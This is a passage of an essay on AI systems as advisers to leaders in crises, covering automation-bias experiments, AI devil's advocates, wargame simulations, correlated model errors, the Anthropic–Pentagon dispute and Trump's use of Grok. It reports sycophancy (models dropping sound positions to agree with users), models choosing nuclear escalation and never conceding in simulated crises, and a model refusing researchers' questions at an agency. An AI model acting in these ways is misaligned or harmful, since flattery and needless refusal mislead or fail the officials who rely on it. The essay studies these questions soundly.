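For *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates in front of them. In each round, half the images had a time limit. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

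The experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI, and time pressure did them less harm. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. This was no more common under time pressure, but the errors were larger and the experts relied on the AI significantly more. Some of the overall improvement could have come from practice, because everyone did the unaided round first.

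More experienced experts relied less on the AI. That is a reason for caution about heads of government, who are seldom experts in the problems they face in a crisis.

Researchers disagree about how firmly the evidence links time pressure to reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the link robust and uses it to test a new measure of reliance, giving people either one hour or four to build a web application with AI tools. Rosbach and colleagues call earlier findings mixed, citing a 2022 study in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, also describes an experiment in which people were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had more time. Perhaps people accept whatever advice is available when they have no opinion yet, but need time to change an opinion they already hold. That would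 fit Kruglanski's finding that pressure makes people easier to persuade before they form an opinion and more resistant afterwards.

In another experiment in the emergency medicine paper, people under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own first judgement. A hurried leader would therefore save the most time by reading the AI's advice first, but that is also when the advice is most likely to anchor the leader's opinion.

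High stakes may not stop people from following wrong AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but also tended to follow the AI more often when it was wrong. The result was a trend, not a firm finding, but it suggests that people can spend extra time on a decision without using it to question the advice.

### An AI devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the option a group favours, whether or not the advocate believes the argument. Researchers have given this job to AI systems, with different results in groups of equals and groups with a hierarchy.

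Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, put 414 people recruited online into 138 groups of three. Each group used text chat to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Everyone knew some of the facts about the candidates, but only one member knew each of the others, so the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what it knew. A third of the groups had no help. In the rest, an AI system followed the chat and stepped in when it calculated that a message would be useful. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It wrote to the whole group in half of the assisted groups and privately to each member in the other half.

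All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (32.6%), and in 26 of 46 (56.5%) with either version of the AI. The groups with AI sent about as many messages as the others and did not report feeling more hurried or mentally strained. This is the best evidence that an AI can challenge a group without taking up much of its time.

Playing devil's advocate was only one of three kinds of help the AI gave at once, so it may have contributed little. Groups counted as correct only if they were unanimous, and groups with AI were more likely to be unanimous, so part of the gain may come from easier agreement. The participants were strangers with no deadline.

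In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups in South Korea, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", to make decisions such as whom to promote. Their instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe choice and the junior a bold one, and the seniors decided whether the junior deserved a bonus. When an AI system regularly posted counterarguments, the juniors rated the decision process at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.8 without it. But across the whole experiment, about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference.

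In another version, the AI also passed on the junior's private objections as if they were its own. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors felt less safe, partly because they saw their arguments dismissed.

Leaders are more like the seniors, who had a preference and the power to insist on it. On this evidence, an AI devil's advocate helps people who lack information but does little to move those who have already chosen. The comparison is rough, because the promotion task had no right answer and the seniors may not have been wrong to stick to their choice.

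The second experiment also shows how designers can reintroduce delays. Lee and colleagues had the AI speak only once every eight messages to avoid overwhelming the group, and one junior complained about the wait. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which describes an earlier experiment with seniors and juniors, warns that too much challenge could overload a group. One participant preferred to decide without the AI if the outcome would be the same, because that took less energy.

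### Models in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the actions involved giving ground, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. An adviser with this tendency might never have suggested removing the American missiles from Turkey, a concession that helped Kennedy end the Cuban missile crisis.

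Twelve of the games had a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one, while Claude's was about 850 in both. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios could explain the change. The deadlines also fixed the turn on which a loss became final without reducing the time a model had to think, so the result may reflect desperation rather than time pressure.

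The models in Payne's games played leaders, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked models to recommend an action to a government. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. For three of the eight models, the share rose when the researchers added sentences saying the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. A frightened leader who described a crisis in those terms might therefore get more aggressive advice from some systems. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and a real adviser could suggest an option that was not listed.

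A model's advice can depend on the language of the question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two fictional countries in which only the language changes, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part when it was a move in a game. A leader who asked directly might get no advice, much as Hugging Face's staff got no help from commercial models that refused to analyse the attack on their company.

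None of these simulations shows whether a model would give way to a leader who disagreed with it, but there is good reason to expect that it would, because language models often adapt to what the user seems to believe. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks, "I should go to the restaurant instead of the movie, right?" A model tends to agree, even if the user reverses the two. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), this tendency comes from training models to win human approval.

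Sycophancy can be hard to notice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists forms that include leaving out an uncomfortable concern, dropping a sound position because the user pushed back, and matching the user's level of confidence. A president who was sure of a plan might therefore get a confident endorsement that left out the main risk. Jensen and colleagues came close to testing this. Their arms control and proliferation questions always included a local official's opinion, but they had no version without it, so they could not measure its effect.

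### The worked example without the delay

In the earlier calculation, a leader follows the majority of advisers who are each right 70% of the time. When hearing each extra adviser subtracted 2 percentage points from the leader's accuracy, the best number of advisers was five. If instant AI advice cuts that penalty to 0.1 points and the advisers make their mistakes independently, the best number rises to 31, and the leader is right 96.0% of the time after the penalty.

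AI advisers probably do not make mistakes independently. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro's way of measuring errors may account for part of the high figure. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have a correlation of 1, even if neither had copied the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that how alike models appear depends on what researchers count as independent and on which models and questions they compare.

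Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, used a different measure, which recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong. They had ten copies of one small model bet on questions with two possible answers, and the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. The researchers used a standard formula in which *N* advisers whose errors have correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4. The market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy working alone. The errors of models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, which made ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent advisers. The researchers traced much of the similarity to training on people's preferences, which also encourages models to agree with their users.

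In the next table, the advisers all give the same answer on a fixed share of questions and judge independently on the rest. That share equals the correlation between their errors. Each adviser after the first subtracts 0.1 points.

| How far the advisers share errors | Correlation | Best number of advisers | Leader is right, after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 31 | 96.0% |
| Partly, as with different model families | 0.4 | 25 | 84.6% |
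| Mostly, as with copies of one model | 0.8 | 15 | 73.6% |
| Completely | 1 | 1 | 70.0% |

The advantage of a very large circle therefore depends on assuming that extra advice carries almost no penalty and that advisers make different mistakes. The second row is probably optimistic, because the formula used by Begin and colleagues implies much less benefit from combining model families. If checking the advice raises the penalty back to 2 points, the best number of advisers in that row falls from 25 to three, and the leader is right only 71.0% of the time, hardly better than with one adviser.

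When errors are mostly shared, an unlimited number of instant AI advisers could raise accuracy by at most 6 points, from 70% to 76%. Adding two human advisers who make independent mistakes raises it by 8.4 points, before accounting for the time they take. So the speed of AI advice is a poor reason to leave out the last two human advisers when they know something different.

Asking copies of a model to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a specialist, helped a little, making ten copies equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters instead of 1.6. The example also assumes that AI advisers are as good as human ones, but Spiro's three models were considerably less accurate than the human forecasters' combined judgement. Those models are now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

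### Beyond the shortage of time

Lack of time is only one of the five causes of narrowing, and the one AI does most to relieve. But AI helps mainly in crises that last hours or days, since missile defence operators with 90 seconds to act could hardly check its recommendation.

Secrecy may still be a reason to leave advisers out. One AI system could stand in for a dozen specialists, each of whom would have to learn the secret and might reveal it in conversation. But if a company hosts the system, the secret passes through that company's computers, which may keep a record that an employee, a court or a hacker could find. A government could run the model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did during its investigation, but it would still have to decide whether to keep a record. Eden probably would not have wanted one, since he had the British copies of the Sèvres protocol destroyed.

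Córdova and colleagues suggest that a system like theirs could help groups that do not want to share sensitive information with an AI, because it had no access to the candidates' ratings. However, it needed to read the group's chat to work, and members had to type their private facts there to share them.

AI can help a leader under strain by raising objections before the leader's opinion hardens, when a human critic may still be on the way. But its speed could also add to the overload that threat-rigidity theory describes, since it can easily write fifty pages when one would do.

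Faster advice does not address a leader's preference for control or for loyal advisers, and a system that tends to agree with its user could even serve as another loyal adviser.

An AI system could partly fill the gaps in a body whose membership was set in advance. For example, it could have raised economic questions at SAGE's first meeting, though it could not have supplied the economic model that even the Treasury lacked.

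A government also chooses its AI adviser, decides which documents it can read and writes its instructions, usually long before the emergency. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that the agency that develops and owns the system could gain influence over the others, and that the agencies with the most money, such as the Department of Defense, are likely to build the best ones. A president who consulted the defence secretary and then the AI might get the same department's assumptions from both.

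## Would leaders switch off an AI adviser that argues with them?

A government that chooses its AI adviser can also get rid of it. Whether a leader in a hurry would do so probably depends on whether the adviser objects by arguing against the leader's plan, slowing it down, or refusing to help with it.

Suppose a defence minister has an hour to decide on a strike. A system that argues gives her a page of reasons against it, which she can read in three minutes or skip. A system that slows her down might hold the order for ten minutes, and she can't skip the wait. If a system refuses to draw up the target list, she must find someone or something else to do it. That might take five minutes if a rival system is already running on the same network, and most of a day if it isn't.

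The minister therefore has the strongest reason to remove a system that refuses, and some reason to remove one that causes delay. Lack of time gives her hardly any reason to remove a system that only argues, because she can ignore it. She might still switch it off because it annoys her or because she doesn't want its objections on file.

### An imaginary missile

The best-documented case of a government trying to get rid of an AI system began with a company's refusal to allow certain uses. Anthropic's Claude models were already running on classified American networks when the company signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department in July 2025. Anthropic did not allow customers to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, took over its AI work that August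 and found these terms too restrictive.

Michael argued from hypothetical emergencies. In one, reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, a Chinese hypersonic missile left the United States 90 seconds to respond. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, while an autonomous response carried little risk because it would happen in space, against something already attacking the country.

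The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a question about a missile attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the exchange to early December 2025. People familiar with the administration told him that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered to exempt missile defence from its ban. A spokesman called the administration's account "patently false" and said every draft of Anthropic's contract language would have allowed missile defence.

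*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the meeting to January and describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official summarised Amodei's reply as an offer to take a call and work it out. Anthropic denied this too.

Michael's recollection supports part of Anthropic's account. He said on a podcast in March that Anthropic offered an exception when he raised the hypersonic missile scenario, then another for drone swarms. He objected that he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Anthropic was apparently willing to exempt missile defence, whatever Amodei said in one meeting. If the contract had already included that exemption, nobody would have needed to call the company in the last 90 seconds.

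Michael's objection to exceptions is stronger than his missile example, because an officer in an unforeseen emergency might have to work out whether a use was allowed. A real operation had also alarmed him. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir, which supplied Claude to the military, whether the forces had used it in the raid. Anthropic described the question as routine. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes Michael imagining that "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" and left American forces at risk. He took this worry to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and says the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on a single supplier.

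On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01pm that Friday to allow "all lawful uses". Officials said that if the company refused, they would use the Defense Production Act to compel it to cooperate and also label it a supply-chain risk. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is indispensable and the second that it is too risky to use.

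Amodei refused on the Thursday. He said that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons and would obey the law, but that a private company should not set limits beyond those in law. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the same day he ordered the attack on Iran. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

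The dispute concerned contract limits and the possibility of a refusal. Neither side described an officer wanting to remove Claude for arguing against a plan. But the ban covered every military use of Claude, including intelligence analysis and operational planning. A government that uses the same system for advice and for carrying out orders can therefore lose the advice in a dispute over one refusal.

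### Three days to agree, seven months to replace

Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. Meanwhile, the military kept using it to help identify targets in the war with Iran. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other systems. The move would be complete about seven months after the ultimatum, which had given Anthropic three days.

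A leader who wants to drop an embedded system during a two-week crisis may therefore be stuck with it. This protection weakens once the government has alternatives. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that by May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. Michael says he wants several suppliers on identical terms. That is a sensible precaution against a breakdown, but it will also make the next system that refuses much easier to replace.

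Some of the difficulty may be reluctance to take the trouble to switch. In the autumn, the health department planned to extend its use of Claude without a competition, saying no other product could continue its existing service. In FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, said this looked like an admission of dependence. She also doubted that only Claude could do the work, because the department had described fairly general chatbot services.

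Courts have ruled differently on the ban. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her order still leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a different law.

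Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court found it reasonable to fear a refusal during operations, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The law did not require the government to show that Anthropic meant harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which criticizes the ruling, points out that Anthropic later resolved those refusals. The court also excused the department for skipping the usual steps before a ban, citing the urgency of national security and the start of the Iran war, although the military kept using Claude in that war.

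Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. Meanwhile, civilian agencies have moved closer to the company. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports an agreement of 27 October that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount.

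### Trump's hours with Grok

Trump seems to have enjoyed taking advice from a different AI system. In October 2026, TIME reported that he had spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, questions during a secret Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. He asked about his presidency, his legacy, and how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro.

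Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) summarises TIME's account, in which an official who was present when Trump questioned Grok said it described Maduro as repressive and deeply unpopular, and predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate his fall. After the raid the following month, people celebrated in the streets, and officials said Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

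The details of the conversation came from one anonymous official, and TIME's report included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. Știrile ProTV's *Dezvăluire Time*, a Romanian report, notes that TIME does not claim that Grok recommended the capture. It is also unclear whether the answer affected Trump's decision. He was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats, so he may only have been looking for confirmation.

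Trump's admiration doesn't show that he prefers flattery either, because Grok's answer was both welcome and, on this account, correct. Telling which he admired would require knowing how he reacted when an AI system correctly predicted something he didn't want to hear. Whether Venezuelans would celebrate is also only part of deciding whether to capture their president, and an adviser could answer that question accurately without mentioning who would govern the country afterwards.

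On 28 October, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) published a letter to Trump from Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia. They complained that he had consulted Grok but not Congress, and argued that the prompts he and his staff submit for official business, and the answers, are presidential records that belong to the United States. Their evidence for the meeting was press coverage, so the letter does not confirm that the meeting took place. According to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats*, the two representatives asked for a closed briefing by 11 November, and the White House said it preserves all records the law requires.

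### Do people want an AI that disagrees?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from ordinary users. In the 2025 preprint of their 2026 *Science* study of flattering chatbots, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

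In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues, 3,285 people in three experiments discussed political topics with chatbots. They preferred the chatbots that agreed with them and chose these over ones that challenged their beliefs. The challenging chatbots made people's views less extreme and less certain, but people saw them as highly biased and the agreeable ones as unbiased.

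That last finding matters because leaders can more respectably dismiss an adviser for bias than for disagreeing with them. The activist who gave Trump a list of National Security Council staff in 2025 accused them of disloyalty, not of giving bad advice.

People also dislike systems that make them think again. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make decisions with help from a simulated AI. Some had to put in effort to get the advice, for example by making their own decision before seeing it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who received a recommendation with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this mistake. A minister who judged an AI adviser by how pleasant it was to use could therefore reject the version that helped her most.

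People don't like every kind of flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later after users complained that it praised almost anything. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the users who had tried it and seemed to like it.

None of these experiments involved heads of government or an emergency. Bad advice does more harm to leaders than to someone chatting about a quarrel with a friend, and some leaders have learned to distrust praise. Kennedy changed the way he took advice after the Bay of Pigs. But a president has more power than a research participant to choose who or what advises him, and may have spent years among people who agree with him. The studies are good evidence that a preference for agreement is common,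 but they do not show how often a minister running a war would act on it.

Leaders may also have no need to switch off an AI adviser, since the seniors in the South Korean experiment mostly kept to their original preference while the AI was running.

### Reasons to keep it

A leader might be more willing to hear objections from an AI adviser than from a colleague. The leader can change course without losing face, because nobody else needs to know that the idea came from a critic. Boris Johnson could have asked a chatbot six times at midnight to explain doubling times, and no official would have written it down.

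An AI system also has no career reason to leak an argument to a newspaper. The public apparently learned about the Grok conversation from a person in the room. But Raskin and Garcia asked whether vendors or other outsiders could see the White House's prompts and the answers, and noted that Musk has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies.

A leader who consults an AI in private loses the people who might notice a mistake. According to a CNN report cited in the letter, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report about nuclear weapons components. Officials discovered in time that its author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. A president who got the same answer in private might have had nobody to check it.

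An AI adviser's lack of ambition also weakens its objections. Anthony Nutting could resign over Suez, and a leader has to consider what a resigning minister might say in public. An AI adviser that only argues poses no such threat, so leaders may find it easier to tolerate, but also easier to disregard.

### Keeping an objecting adviser in use

A government could have the adviser on by default, so that a leader has to act to silence it. This setting should apply only to decisions where there is time to read an objection. For missile defence, the adviser should challenge the standing orders while people are writing them, not the operator who has 90 seconds to act. For everything else, the adviser could turn back on automatically after a set period. A minister who silenced it during a bad night would find it on again the next morning and have to decide again whether to silence it, much as Cato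 wants emergency declarations to lapse unless legislators renew them.

Setting an AI adviser to challenge leaders by default works only on the official system. Trump's conversation with Grok took place in a meeting with the chatbot's owner, and no setting on a government network could have added a second opinion. A leader who wants an agreeable answer can find one on a phone. Officials could still send the challenging system's assessment to everyone attending the final meeting, so that the others would see it even if the leader ignored it.

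The adviser should also speak before the leader states a view, when people under pressure are easier to persuade, as in the 1993 mock juries. An AI model also can't defer to a preference it hasn't been given. Staff could write the question neutrally and ask for the strongest case against each option. This would not have helped with Eden, who had made up his mind about Nasser months earlier.

Recording the AI adviser's objection would make it harder to ignore. The leader might have to take a minute to write one sentence saying why the objection did not change the decision. A leader who expects to explain the decision later may also read more carefully, as Webster's alcohol experiment suggests. SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions, which is another reason to keep a record.

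A permanent record of a leader's exchanges with an AI adviser conflicts with the privacy that makes the adviser attractive. If every question might reach a congressional committee within a year, a president may stop asking the embarrassing ones, or ask them on someone else's device. One compromise would be to seal exploratory questions for a long period and immediately record only the adviser's objection to a final decision and the leader's reply. Even that would fail if leaders avoided the official system or destroyed its records, as Anthony Eden tried to do with the Sèvres protocol.
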